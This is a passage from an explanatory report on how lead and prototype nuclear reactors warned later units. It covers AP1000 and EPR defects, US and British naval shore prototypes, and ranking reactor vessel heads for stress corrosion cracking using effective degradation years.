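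Curtiss-Wright, which made the AP1000's main pumps, began testing them in September 2009, when Sanmen 1 was already under construction. The first two pumps for Sanmen 1 passed in June 2012. But in January 2013 a test of a similar pump revealed possible defects, and China's State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation, which had received four pumps, sent three back to the United States for new parts (World Nuclear News' *Main AP1000 pumps pass qualification tests*). A piece of blade had broken off the impeller, the wheel that drives the water. Curtiss-Wright told the NRC that the most likely physical cause was a casting flaw, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 pumps China-bound again*.

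Engineers who dismantled pumps after testing also found pitting, heat damage and worn-out bearings in the parts that carry the rotor's weight. They changed the materials, the bearing design, the manufacturing process and how operators would run the pumps. In February 2015 China's nuclear regulator, NNSA, barred the manufacturer from delivering any pumps until a prototype had passed at least 15 kinds of test.

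NNSA had already been skeptical in 2012, when its inspectors learned that a lead pump showed slight wear after 500 hours and 553 starts and stops. The test report described the wear as acceptable, but NNSA did not think this proved that the pump could last 60 years. The final tests in 2015 ran for more than 1,600 hours, with more than 600 starts and stops. That is many starts and stops for a power-plant pump, but 1,600 hours is only about 0.3 percent of 60 years, so the tests were much better at revealing fatigue than slow wear.

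All eight AP1000s then under construction could benefit from the redesign before they ran, mostly because factory tests had exposed the pump problems before Sanmen 1 started. The problems mainly affected Sanmen 1 by delaying it. Its owners had once expected it to generate electricity in 2014, and the Chinese developer blamed part of the delay on the pumps, according to Fox Business' *Design problems delay nuclear plants in China*.

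The long tests did not catch every problem. In 2016 NRC inspectors found that Curtiss-Wright had welded the pumps' flywheel enclosures with a different alloy from the one in the design specification. They found this by checking how the company had turned the specification into drawings and welding instructions.

A pump also failed during startup testing at Vogtle 4. In October 2023 staff found a motor fault in one of the four pumps, and replacing the pump took about 85 days. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Georgia Power, the plant's main owner, called the fault an "isolated event". Georgia Power's *Thirtieth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2024) says the delay was shorter because the company had a spare pump on site, bought in advance, and notes from China, where the operator of another AP1000 had already replaced a pump.

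### What the first hot tests found

Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 completed their hot functional tests in 2016. MDEP's *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021) describes several faults that are hard to find without a complete plant. Pipes in one safety-related system vibrated too much. Shielding inside the containment building did not perform as expected, and insulation did not keep one part of the structure from getting too hot. At Sanmen 1, some valves also malfunctioned in the automatic depressurization system, which lowers the reactor's pressure in an emergency so that cooling water can flow in.

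The designer changed the pipework, and the vibration fell to an acceptable level in further tests. But the problem was still there when Sanmen 1 started up in 2018. Workers then retightened the fasteners, which greatly reduced the vibration, and the regulators concluded that staff should keep monitoring the system during shutdowns.

During the same startup, operators in the control room heard a noise that grew as they raised power and disappeared when they lowered it. Steam flowing through the main pipes sent vibration through the building. The noise met regulations at full power, so the designer left improvements in China for later. Vogtle's builders could act sooner because their steam pipes were not yet in use. In April 2019 the NRC approved moving some branch pipes and changing the type of valve on them. Vogtle also received the revised shielding.

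Some faults came to light only at the second Sanmen unit. During one test, operators followed their written procedure for a backup power system and, as a result, lost power and triggered safety equipment. In another, staff shut the reactor down from outside the main control room, and valves that regulate the water supply to the steam generators did not respond as expected. MDEP does not record either problem at Sanmen 1. A second plant of the same design can therefore reveal new faults, partly because its staff may operate it differently.

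A first test can also reveal an error in the designers' prediction rather than in the machine. Coolant pumps have heavy flywheels so that they keep pushing water through the core for a while after losing power. The pumps at Haiyang 1 did not meet the original criterion for this. The designer recalculated the criterion using newer data on the pumps, then repeated the safety analysis, which still showed enough margin. NNSA accepted the new criterion. This was reasonable if the analysis was sound, but changing a criterion after a failure risks error, and MDEP advises regulators to require a proper justification for any such change.

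### Tests that later plants could skip

The AP1000's designers required some tests at every plant and nine others only at the first plants, including seven at the first plant alone. For example, engineers put temperature sensors in a large tank of water inside the containment to see how evenly the water warmed as it absorbed heat from the reactor. They also tested whether flowing water made the structures inside the reactor vessel vibrate. Other tests checked what happens when a control rod is out of line with its group, and whether the plant can follow daily changes in electricity demand.

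The other two tests were for the first three plants. One measured how water circulates through the tanks that supply emergency cooling water, and the other opened valves to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system. Testing three plants gives engineers some idea of how much the results vary, though the sample is small.

The theory is that these tests measure a property of the design, such as how heat moves through a tank of a certain shape, so the results should be the same in every copy. Repeating them takes time and money, and some put the equipment through severe changes in temperature or pressure that use up part of its life.

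Southern Nuclear, which built and operates Vogtle 3 and 4 for their owners, had planned to do all nine tests. In August 2018 it began asking the NRC to accept the Chinese results instead. Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment* argues that the equipment came from the same standard design and that no change specific to the Chinese plants would affect the results. The company compared China's quality-assurance rules with the American ones, read the test procedures line by line, and sent two employees to watch tests at Sanmen 2. Between January 2019 and January 2020, the NRC approved four requests that together covered all nine tests.

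The regulators in MDEP had already agreed on 21 conditions for relying on another plant's tests. MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021) finds that Vogtle met most of those that applied, but not all:

- no independent panel of experts had overseen the tests;
- Westinghouse had not made a statement on whether it was appropriate to skip them; and
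- the NRC did not consider the practice that Vogtle's operators would lose.

One reason was timing. Southern Nuclear decided to rely on the early tests only after the Chinese plants had done them, and by then it was too late to appoint a panel. MDEP concluded that the missing conditions were unnecessary for safety under US rules and recommended softening or dropping them. But the NRC was one of the three regulators behind this conclusion, so it was partly reviewing its own decision. An independent panel would be most useful in this situation, because the owner of the later plant saves money if everyone agrees that the test is unnecessary.

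Another of the 21 conditions requires every plant to perform any test that shows whether workers have manufactured and installed equipment correctly. This seems hard to dispute, because an identical design does not guarantee that every plant has all its parts.

### The missing plates at Vogtle 3

In December 2022, as Vogtle 3 heated up after fuel loading, pipes in its depressurization system vibrated enough to set off an alarm. *Draft LAR for Vogtle 3&4 PSM 1/11/23* (Chamberlain, 2023), a draft request to the NRC, calls the vibration "uncharacteristic of other AP1000 plants". Staff inspected the pipes on January 4, 2023, and found that the builders had never installed the plates that should sit between the pipe and its clamps at two supports.

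Tests in China could not have found this mistake, because it was made in Georgia. Vogtle 3's hot functional tests in 2021 did not reveal it either. According to Southern Nuclear, the pipes responded differently after the plant was cooled and reheated. Skipping the pressure-release test probably made no difference, because that test covers the system's first three stages of valves and the missing plates were on fourth-stage pipes.

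Plant rules allowed the pipes to be out of service for only 72 hours, but the repair would take about ten days. The company applied for an emergency change to the rules on January 12, and the NRC approved it the next day (Gleaves, 2023, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*). The reactor had not yet started a chain reaction, so its fuel was producing no heat for the system to remove.

A year later, pipes in the same system vibrated at Vogtle 4. ANS's *Vogtle-4 startup delayed to Q2* reports that one pipe needed more bracing, according to a Georgia Power spokesman, and that the delay was expected to cost the owners at least $30 million. Georgia Power described the vibration and the remedy as similar to those at Vogtle 3 and other AP1000s, which seems to conflict with the earlier statement that Vogtle 3's vibration was unusual. Possibly the design is prone to vibration in these pipes and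 the missing plates made it worse. MDEP does not identify the pipes that vibrated in China, so its account can't show whether this is right. The earlier plants had shown what to look for, but it still took a test at Vogtle 4 to find the problem there.

### The pressurizer line at Olkiluoto 3

The EPR's first serious vibration problem appeared in the surge line, the pipe between the reactor's cooling circuit and the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the circuit's pressure steady. Olkiluoto 3's hot functional tests ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and finished 50 days late because this pipe shook more than expected. NucNet's *Generation IIII unit is about nine years behind schedule* reports that the Finnish regulator, STUK, called the vibration "the biggest open issue" from the tests.

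The operator, TVO, chose to fit absorbers containing bitumen, the sticky material in asphalt. This raised a new concern that the bitumen could interfere with the reactor's safety systems if it escaped. Researchers at LUT University (2019) tested this until January 2019 and found a way to prevent it. STUK approved the design, and TVO began fitting the absorbers before loading fuel (World Nuclear News' *TVO starts work to resolve Olkiluoto 3 vibration issue*).

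At the time, Nuclear Engineering International reported no suggestion that other EPRs would have the vibration problem. But IRSN's *Retour d'expérience des projets d'EPR dans le monde* (2022), a review by France's technical institute for nuclear safety, lists surge line vibration among the difficulties EDF had with its own EPR project. The tests at Olkiluoto 3 therefore seem to have exposed a design weakness years before Flamanville 3 began operating. The finding was much less timely for Taishan 1, which entered commercial operation seven months after the Finnish tests ended.

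In October 2022, during Olkiluoto 3's trial operation, TVO also found cracks in the impellers of all four main feedwater pumps, which return water to the steam generators. The cracks delayed regular electricity production until the following spring. The pumps belong to the turbine side of the plant, where Olkiluoto 3 has Siemens equipment and the other EPRs have turbines from a different supplier. Finding a fault in a lead plant is less useful to later plants where their equipment differs.

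### Fuel damage at Taishan 1

News broke in June 2021 that fuel rods at Taishan 1 were leaking radioactive gas into the cooling water. NNSA estimated that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 rods had damaged cladding. That was less than 0.01 percent of the rods, and the design allowed for 0.25 percent (World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*). The reactor was in its second refueling cycle, so a successful first cycle had not proved that the fuel was sound.

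EDF, which owns part of the plant, agreed that the radioactivity was within the Chinese limits. But it said its rules in France would have required a shutdown to assess the damage and stop it from getting worse, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Unit 1 of China's Taishan NPP taken off line for repair*. The operator shut the reactor down that summer for about a year. The disagreement mattered for the other EPRs because engineers could not examine the fuel while the lead plant was running.

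The cause is disputed. CRIIRAD, a French group that campaigns on radiation, said a whistleblower in the nuclear industry had reported that abnormal vibration damaged the fuel assemblies, including their grids. The source blamed the flow of water through the EPR's vessel, which would be a defect in the design shared by all EPRs. In a letter to the French regulator, CRIIRAD (2021) asked whether tests on a one-fifth-scale model in 2007 and 2008 had already shown a problem with the flow. If so, engineers had a warning more than a decade before Taishan 1 started. These are allegations, and EDF gave a less alarming account in January 2022, saying inspectors had found mechanical wear in parts of some assemblies, of a kind already known from other French reactors. Wear and vibration are compatible explanations, because vibration can cause wear.

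EDF had not yet loaded fuel into Flamanville 3 in 2021, so it had time to consider the findings before startup. Van Evert (2025), in *Problems for new Flamanville reactor are piling up*, an article for an anti-nuclear group, reports that EDF nevertheless changed its plans after the reactor had started, deciding to rearrange the core and replace some of the fuel because of what happened at Taishan 1 during its second cycle. Fuel is easier to change than most parts of a reactor because operators replace some of it at every refueling.

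### Steel and welds at Flamanville 3

The best-known defects at Flamanville 3 came from its manufacturing and construction. In April 2015 the French regulator, ASN, announced that the steel in the top and bottom of the reactor vessel contained too much carbon in places, which can make steel less resistant to cracking. Tests revealed this after workers had installed the vessel. ASN later allowed EDF to use the vessel with extra inspections, but required EDF to replace the removable top. EDF planned to do so during the reactor's first major shutdown, due to begin in late 2026.

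In 2018 EDF announced defects in welds on the main steam pipes, including some that the original inspections had missed. The next year ASN told EDF to repair eight welds in a part of the containment that was very hard to reach. These defects could be found without running the reactor, and better inspection in the factory or on the building site could have found them years earlier, when the repairs would have been simpler.

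IRSN found similar weaknesses in the civil works. ASN's inspectors, who visited the site about 25 times a year, saw poor methods for placing concrete and steel reinforcement, as well as faulty welds in the containment's steel lining. IRSN blames much of this on EDF's decision to separate the engineers who designed the buildings from those who prepared the detailed construction plans, some of which were finished just before work was due to start. EDF then created a team to link the engineering studies with the construction work, and supervised its contractors more closely. Later projects can make similar changes even if their reactors are different.

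Hinkley Point C had the best chance to benefit. EDF poured the first concrete for its reactor building in December 2018, after the problems with the vessel steel, steam-pipe welds and surge line had been discovered, so it could account for all of them in its orders and plans. But the plant's design differs from Flamanville 3's. EDF said in January 2024 that British regulations had required about 7,000 design changes, with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. Each change makes it less safe to assume that a part that worked in France will work the same way in Britain.

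### Did the lead plants protect their successors?

The first AP1000 and EPR reactors mostly revealed faults early enough to fix them before the next reactor operated, but they did much less to prevent expensive changes during construction.

| Defect | Found | State of a later unit at that time | Timing of the fix in the later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 pump impeller and bearings | From January 2013 | Haiyang 1 under construction | Before operation |
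| AP1000 shielding | 2016 | Vogtle 3 under construction | Before operation |
| AP1000 control-room noise | 2018 | Vogtle 3 under construction | Before operation |
| Vibrating pipes at Vogtle 3 | December 2022 | Vogtle 4 eight months from fuel loading | Before operation, after its own test |
| EPR vessel steel | Announced in 2015 | Hinkley Point C not begun | EDF knew before construction |
| EPR surge-line vibration | By May 2018 | Hinkley Point C not begun | EDF knew before construction |
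| EPR steam-pipe welds | Announced in 2018 | Hinkley Point C not begun | EDF knew before construction |
| Taishan 1 fuel damage | June 2021 | Flamanville 3 under construction | Partly a retrofit, after startup |

The three cases in which EDF knew of the defect before construction all concern Hinkley Point C, where construction began 13 years later than at Olkiluoto 3. Every other successor in the table was already under construction when the defect was found. The table also makes the lead plants look somewhat more useful than they were, because it includes faults that engineers found by testing pumps and steel before any reactor had run. Some successors might have found the same faults in their own hot tests, so the earlier plants may have saved them time rather than prevented an accident.

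Reactors that started construction after 2020 are a better test, because the first AP1000s had already been running for years by then. Builders poured the first concrete for Haiyang 3, which uses the Chinese version of the design, in July 2022. It has since completed its hot functional tests, and its owner expects it to be fully operational in 2027 (World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit*). That would be about five years after construction began, compared with more than nine for Sanmen 1. Fixing the coolant pumps before construction must have helped, but so did having experienced builders and suppliers, and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

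In the United States, Westinghouse now wants to make Vogtle 4 the model for all new AP1000s. The company's interim chief executive, Dan Sumner, said that customers could then avoid the technology risk of a design that nobody has built (NucNet, *Westinghouse sets Vogtle-4 as AP1000 reactor benchmark*, 2026). In April 2026 the NRC (2026) began a four-month review of an application to update the certified design to match Vogtle 3 and 4 as built. This was the agency's first review of such an update based on actual construction and operation. Copying a working plant should spare later builders many of the design changes that Vogtle needed, but they will still have to check for construction errors, such as missing plates on pipe supports.

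## Did land-based naval reactors warn the submarines in time?

Land-based reactors gave the American and British navies time to fix several faults before submarines went to sea with them. But after the best-known warning, from a British reactor in 2012, the Royal Navy had to decide, before it knew what had gone wrong, whether to refuel a submarine.

A submarine's crew depends on its reactor to get home, and inspecting or replacing the core is slow. In the 1950s workers had to dry-dock the boat and cut open its hull, which could keep it out of service for up to two years, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2024). Submarines of the same class also share a reactor design, so a shared defect could keep all of them in port. A naval reactor ashore has no crew to bring home and, unlike the first AP1000s and EPRs, no electricity customers to supply. Its operators can therefore run it hard and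 stop it whenever they want to look inside.

### The Idaho prototype and the Nautilus

The US Navy's first shore reactor, S1W, stood inside a section of submarine hull in the Idaho desert. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the program, had it built at the same time as USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, and required the two to have identical dimensions, according to Idaho National Laboratory. In late 1952, before S1W had run, he was pressing the shipyard to finish Nautilus as much as five months early, which would have left less time to learn from the prototype (Hewlett and Duncan, *Nuclear Navy*, 1974).

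S1W started its first chain reaction on March 30, 1953. Two months later its steam was driving a turbine. Operators then raised the power in steps of 5 percent and checked the whole plant after each step. Heat moved through the plant as engineers had predicted, and radiation levels were well below what they had calculated.

In June the engineers planned a 24-hour run at full power, long enough to collect the physics data. Rickover extended it to about 100 hours, roughly the time a submarine would need to cross the Atlantic, and the crew plotted an imaginary voyage from Nova Scotia to Ireland. After about 60 hours, equipment began to fail. Idaho National Laboratory describes leaks in a condenser tube and a steam generator, then a failed control that let the water level drop and made the power erratic. Hewlett and Duncan list different faults, including erratic instruments and strange noises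 from a coolant pump. Some engineers wanted to stop, but Rickover refused. The crew cut the power to half, restored the water level and completed the simulated crossing in 96 hours.

A 24-hour run would have ended well before any of these faults appeared. Hewlett and Duncan note that the reactor's core and control rods, which designers had given the most attention, worked throughout the run. Soon afterward, Rickover wrote that the program was having trouble with valves and controls, and was making changes to Nautilus as soon as it learned they were needed. Nautilus was ready for its first sea trials in January 1955, about 19 months after the run.

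Four days at high power was too short a run to show how long a core would last. Westinghouse, which developed the reactor, had samples of fuel and metal irradiated in a nearby test reactor until they had received a lifetime's dose. These tests showed early on that radiation made stainless-steel welds stronger but more brittle. The Navy also examined used cores. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cores and Competencies* (2024) reports that Nautilus had used up its first core by February 1957, after 62,562 miles. The Navy sent the core to Idaho, where technicians cut samples from used cores underwater to see how the cladding had held up.

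Cores eventually lasted 20 years or more, as long as the ships themselves, which made it harder to find problems in a prototype before they appeared in the submarines. A shore reactor that runs at the same pace as a submarine's takes 20 years to reach the end of a 20-year core, so it can stay usefully ahead only by starting early or running harder.

The Navy also tried cooling a reactor with liquid sodium instead of water. It built a shore prototype, S1G, in New York State, and a submarine, USS Seawolf. According to Defense Media Network, Seawolf's reactor was the Navy's only one of this type, and the Navy eventually shelved it as unsuccessful. The shore prototype did not save the Navy the expense of trying sodium at sea. But because the Navy had developed water-cooled reactors at the same time, it could continue with those.

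### Britain's first shore reactor

The Royal Navy started its first shore reactor in January 1965 at Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland. HMS Valiant, the first submarine with the same type of plant, entered service in 1966. The shore reactor ran for 19 years and was used to test three core designs and train more than 3,000 operators.

The prototype reactor at Vulcan revealed some important faults. Hurford, the naval officer in charge of the site, describes cracks in the welds of small pipes made of Inconel, a nickel alloy, in his 1992 account, *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment*. Builders found the cracks while assembling the prototype, and the Navy switched to stainless steel for the submarines. The prototype later revealed a serious problem with water swirling inside the core, and engineers developed a remedy and fitted it to the submarines.

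However, changing the submarines' pipes made the prototype less like them. Its own main pipes were mild steel, and its builders replaced the cracked Inconel with a steel alloy. Hurford considered it representative only after a refit in 1973, when workers installed stainless steel in much of the plant. It then ran for about ten more years, while the earliest submarine plants served for more than 25. Hurford concluded that ten years was too short for generic age-related defects to appear.

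In 1990 a defense minister told Parliament that "no defects were discovered" in this reactor (Hansard (1990), the official record of debates). This statement is hard to reconcile with Hurford's list, unless the minister was excluding pipework faults and faults that engineers had already fixed.

### The second shore reactor

Dounreay's second reactor, the Shore Test Facility, opened in 1987 to test the PWR2, which would power the Vanguard class of missile submarines. The facility had a representative reactor and main cooling circuit but no propulsion machinery, which the Navy tested elsewhere. The plan was to use up half the test core's life before Vanguard's machinery first ran.

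In March 1989 the motors that moved the control rods began to stall intermittently. Engineers modified them, but the new version had its own problems in early 1991 and needed more work. Vanguard did not enter service until 1993, so the Navy had about four years to deal with a fault that could have disabled the submarine. The investigations also interrupted the reactor's running. It made up lost time in the second half of 1991, when it burned fuel at more than twice the rate of any earlier six-month period, and by the end of the year it had used 36 percent of the core's life.

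In 2002 the shore reactor began running a newer core design. The Navy was soon fitting the same design to Vanguard, in a refit that was still unfinished in September 2004 (Hansard, 2004). The other three submarines of the class received it at their own refits, and the Navy's new Astute-class attack submarines had it from the start. The shore core had a head start of only about two years on Vanguard's, the first in a submarine. To increase that lead, operators ran the shore core "hard and flat out", as the defense secretary, Philip Hammond, later said in a debate (reprinted in Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2014).

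### The breach in the fuel cladding

In January 2012 staff at Dounreay detected low levels of radioactivity in the water around the core. They shut the reactor down, investigated, and restarted it in November with the regulator's agreement. Engineers traced the radioactivity to a microscopic breach in the cladding of one fuel element. They had to develop a new technique to find the breach, and that work would have been far harder in a submarine's cramped reactor compartment.

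Hammond's statement to Parliament of March 6, 2014, *Nuclear submarines*, gave three possible causes of the fault: the core's age, its unusually hard use, or chance. If age or total fuel use was to blame, the submarines' cores would eventually reach the same point. If the fault came from running at such high intensity, they might never develop it. If it was chance, a breach could happen in any core at any time. None of the submarines had ever shown a similar fault, but this did little to show which cause was right, because their cores had burned much less of their fuel.

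Hammond decided to refuel Vanguard anyway. It was the oldest of the four missile submarines and had the most heavily used core. It was also due to enter dock in late 2015 for about three and a half years, and he expected the refueling to fit within that time. Waiting might have meant bringing the submarine back for a long, unscheduled repair, which would have put at risk Britain's practice of keeping at least one of the four on patrol at all times. Hammond estimated the cost at £120 million, plus about £150 million to keep open the option of refueling the next oldest submarine, HMS Victorious, in 2018.

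The shore reactor's lead gave the Navy time to act on the breach but not to find its cause first. To find the cause, engineers needed to examine the shore core, which was still running, and Vanguard would not be due in dock again for years. Refueling the submarine was therefore a reasonable precaution.

The refit proved more disruptive than Hammond expected. Vanguard spent seven and a half years in the dockyard, according to the BBC's *Nuclear submarine leaves port after refit delay*. Janes, a defense publisher, attributes the overrun to technical issues and the Covid-19 pandemic, and reports that costs rose significantly. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the refueling. The refueling was meant to protect the patrols, but the refit that included it left the fleet one submarine short for about four years longer than planned.

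In November 2018 the government announced that Victorious did not need refuelling, citing an "evidence-based assessment" (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The government did not explain what had caused the breach or say whether engineers had examined the damaged fuel by then. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Vanguard's old core was in danger. The decision on Victorious doesn't prove that Vanguard's core was sound, because Vanguard's had been used more.

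### Secrecy and safety

Hammond's announcement came more than two years after staff detected the radioactivity. Opposition politicians called for a parliamentary inquiry, The Herald reported. Hammond had told Parliament that there was no detectable leak from the sealed cooling circuit. Friends of the Earth Scotland's *HMS Vulcan nuclear reactor leak* said later press reports had shown this was untrue. It also accused the ministry of waiting months to tell regulators and then asking them to keep quiet. Hammond said that the rules did not require notification of such a minor event, that the ministry had informed the regulators anyway, and that discharges from the site had not measurably changed (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Submarines*, 2014).

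The secrecy prevented independent experts from questioning the ministry's conclusions. It need not have delayed the warning to the submarines, because the ministry was responsible for both the submarines and the shore reactor.

Hammond described the risk of a similar breach at sea as submarines being unavailable, not unsafe. But RUSI, a British defense think tank, argued in *The UK's Naval Nuclear Reactors* that such a fault on patrol would endanger the crew as well as force the submarine off duty.

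### Replacing the prototype with models

The government had announced in November 2011, two months before the breach, that it would stop testing new cores at Dounreay after 2015. For the next reactor, the PWR3, it would rely on computer models, comparisons with existing reactors, and tests of individual components. Ministers were confident enough in the technology to decide that they didn't need a prototype (Hansard (2011)).

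After the breach, Hammond had the decision reviewed by three nuclear experts, Robin Grimes, Sue Ion and Andrew Sherry. Their report, which the ministry released with many passages blacked out, appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Request for Information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) 2000* (2017). They judged the decision valid, for several reasons:

- a prototype could not start before the first PWR3 submarine, so it would have no lead;
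- it would cost about £1 billion to build, and would take parts and staff away from the submarines;
- regulators would demand as rigorous a safety case for it as for a submarine, so it would not replace any of the other testing; and
- the PWR3's components derived from ones already used in the PWR2, on which the Navy had decades of data.

Tests without nuclear fuel also let engineers push equipment to failure, which they could not do with a working reactor. Engineers had already removed the fuel from Dounreay's first prototype and converted it into a rig for simulating severe leaks of cooling water, with electric heaters replacing the core in later trials. Hurford expected the rig to have simulated more than 400 serious accidents by the time it closed in August 1992.

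But the panel also described what the Navy would lose. A model can't reveal a physical effect that its designers left out, and it can create false confidence if its starting assumptions are wrong. Test rigs can miss problems that arise only when the whole plant runs together. The panel thought some rigs would have to run for very long periods to reveal slow changes, but the ministry had funded the testing program only up to the decision to build the submarines. The panel also criticized a "culture of optimism". Fuel leaks are routine in civil reactors, and the program had listed them as a risk, but the breach still came as a surprise.

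The argument from experience with the PWR2 has a further weakness. The panel relied partly on the similarity of the PWR3's components to the PWR2's, but Hammond had assured Parliament that the breach did not reduce confidence in the PWR3 because it was "based on a completely different design". Both could be right if the core is new and the surrounding equipment is familiar, but then the existing data would be least useful for the core, the part that Dounreay was best at testing. Rolls-Royce, which designs the reactors, had concluded that a design that went beyond existing knowledge would probably need a prototype.

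The claim that a prototype would have come too late is also hard to check. The PWR2 shore facility took about eight years from the start of construction to opening. At that pace, one begun in 2011, when ministers chose the PWR3, would have opened in about 2019, nine years before the first new submarine was due. The panel expected stricter safety standards to make a new facility harder to build, and its reactor would have had to come from the submarines' production line. The blacked-out passages may contain stronger reasons. Even so, part of the problem was that the ministry decided against a prototype before it had settled the reactor's design.

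The shore reactor shut down for the last time in July 2015 (Ministry of Defence, *Defence Minister Philip Dunne talks about the shut down of the Vulcan*, 2015). By then, the government had accepted the panel's recommendation to review whether the program had enough skills and facilities to manage without a shore reactor (Parallel Parliament, *Written Statements*, 2015). Dounreay remains in use for managing fuel until at least April 2027 (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2025).

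The first PWR3 core to age will be the one in the first submarine. Its lead over the second will depend mainly on how far apart the two submarines enter service, because the Navy can't run a submarine on patrol at full power just to find out when its fuel fails.

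## Can aging reactors be ranked so that the likeliest to crack are inspected first?

Engineers can usefully rank reactors for inspection if they know what drives the cracking. In the United States, a calculation based on operating time and temperature ranked most of the reactors with cracked vessel heads near the top. But in 2021 a different kind of cracking turned up in the newest series of reactors then operating in France, which a ranking by age would have put last.

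The reactor ranked most likely to crack is a fleet leader that engineers choose by calculated susceptibility instead of by hours or flights.

### How stress corrosion cracking works

Stress corrosion cracking requires a susceptible metal, tension, and a corrosive environment. The tension can come from water pressure or from welding, because a weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the surrounding metal. Heat speeds up the process. A crack can take years to form, so a part may seem immune only because it has not been hot and under stress for long enough.

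In 1959 the French researcher Henri Coriou cracked samples of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy used in many reactors, by holding them under strain in pure water at 350°C for nine months. Other researchers failed to reproduce the result and suspected that his water was contaminated. Coriou replied that he had strained his samples more and waited longer. The NRC's *U.S. Plant Experience With Alloy 600 Cracking and Boric Acid Corrosion* (2005) reports that by the early 1980s steam generator tubes made of the alloy were cracking in power plants.

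Thicker parts cracked later, roughly in order from hottest to coolest. Cracks appeared in pressurizer fittings in the mid-1980s, in the top of the reactor vessel in the 1990s, in the pipes that carry hot water away from the vessel in the late 1990s, and in the bottom of a vessel in 2003. The pressurizer, the hottest of these, was in effect the fleet leader for the cooler parts of the same plant.

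### The leak at Bugey 3

A reactor vessel has a removable steel lid, called the head. Dozens of Alloy 600 tubes, called nozzles, pass through it and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. On September 23, 1991, during the pressure test that French reactors undergo every ten years, one of the 65 nozzles at Bugey 3 leaked. Inspectors then found the same kind of defect at Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 1, according to the incident notice in Laka Foundation's *Defects in Bugey and Fessenheim Power Plant Reactor Vessel Heads*. The leaking crack was about 50 millimeters long on the inside of the nozzle but only about 2 millimeters on the outside.

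Age was a poor guide to which heads would crack. Bugey 3 leaked after about 10 years, while inspectors found no cracks at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin after 23. Another French reactor, Cattenom 2, needed a new head after about four years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes these cases and explains why French experts distrusted calculated rankings. Engineers could not measure the stresses that straightening and machining had left in each nozzle, and even identical specimens of Alloy 600 cracked at very different times.

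The French regulator therefore relied on direct inspection. It required operators to examine the bare metal of the head at every refueling, and to test nozzles with eddy currents even if they showed no sign of cracking. Deeper cracks were inspected more often, from every three years for those less than 3 millimeters deep to every year for those deeper than 5. EDF used the results to decide which heads to replace first.

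Frequent inspection was expensive enough to make replacement attractive, and by about 2004 EDF had replaced 42 of 54 heads. Like American utilities, EDF ranked its reactors, but it used measured cracks, whereas the American utilities relied mainly on a calculation.

### Ranking the American reactors

In 1993 the NRC accepted the American industry's view that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern, since the cracks were expected to run along the nozzles and leak visibly long before a nozzle failed. In 1997 the industry ranked its plants by susceptibility. It calculated that Arkansas Nuclear One's first unit would need more than 15 further years at full power to reach the condition of the leading plant, but inspectors found a leaking nozzle at the Arkansas unit in February 2001. The model used for the ranking covered the nozzle metal but not the welds that attached the nozzles,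 and some of the new cracks were in the welds.

That same month, inspectors at Oconee 3 in South Carolina saw small deposits of boric acid around nine of the 69 nozzles. Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, and a leak leaves it behind as crystals. During repairs, workers found cracks extending almost halfway around two of the nozzles. A crack running around a nozzle is more dangerous than one running along it, because the pressure could eventually eject the nozzle, leaving a hole in the vessel. An earlier industry analysis had concluded that a crack of this kind would take more than 40 years to become a safety concern.

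The NRC's *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001) used a new industry model that ranked plants by how many more years at full power each would need to match Oconee 3's combination of time and temperature. Plants within 5 years were rated as having high susceptibility, those between 5 and 30 years moderate, and the rest low. The agency wanted the highly susceptible plants inspected by December 31, 2001. It acknowledged that the model had "large uncertainties and no predictive capability" but considered it a starting point.

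In February 2003, the NRC's *All Pressurized Water Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses* (2003) made a version of this calculation compulsory. Each operator had to work out its vessel head's *effective degradation years*, or EDY, which convert time at the head's actual temperature into the equivalent time at 600°F:

EDY = Σ ΔEFPYⱼ × exp[−(Q/R)(1/Tⱼ − 1/T_ref)]

ΔEFPYⱼ is the operating time, in years at full power, that the head spent at temperature Tⱼ. The sum has one term for each period at a different temperature, because some plants lowered their head temperature partway through their lives. Q is the activation energy, which determines how strongly temperature affects the start of cracking. The NRC set it at 50 kilocalories per mole. R is the gas constant, 0.001103 kilocalories per mole per degree Rankine. Temperatures are in degrees Rankine (degrees Fahrenheit plus 459.67), so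 T_ref, 600°F, is 1,059.67.

American vessel heads ran at between about 560°F and 605°F. For a head at 605°F, T is 1,064.67 and the exponent is +0.20, so each year counts as e^0.20, or 1.22 EDY. For a head at 560°F, T is 1,019.67 and the exponent is −1.68, so each year counts as 0.19 EDY.

| | Head at 605°F | Head at 560°F |
|---|---|---|
| EDY after 10 years at full power | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| EDY after 40 years at full power | 48.9 | 7.5 |
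| Years at full power to reach 12 EDY | 9.8 | 64 |

A head that runs 45°F hotter than another ages about six and a half times as fast, so after 10 years it has aged considerably more than the cooler head has after 40. This result depends heavily on the activation energy, Q. For the growth of an existing crack, engineers use about 31 kilocalories per mole, which would reduce the ratio to 3.2.

The order put heads above 12 EDY in the high category, along with any head that had already cracked. Operators had to examine the bare metal of these heads and test their nozzles at every refueling. For heads between 8 and 12 EDY, they could alternate the two inspections from one refueling to the next, and for those below 8, they could wait several years.

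An early version of the formula also included the stress in the nozzle, raised to the fourth power, and a factor for the metal's susceptibility. Engineers dropped both because they could not reliably calculate the stress in individual nozzles or describe how the metal's fine structure affected cracking. The remaining formula is easy to apply, but it gives two heads with the same temperature history the same score, even if one contains much poorer metal.

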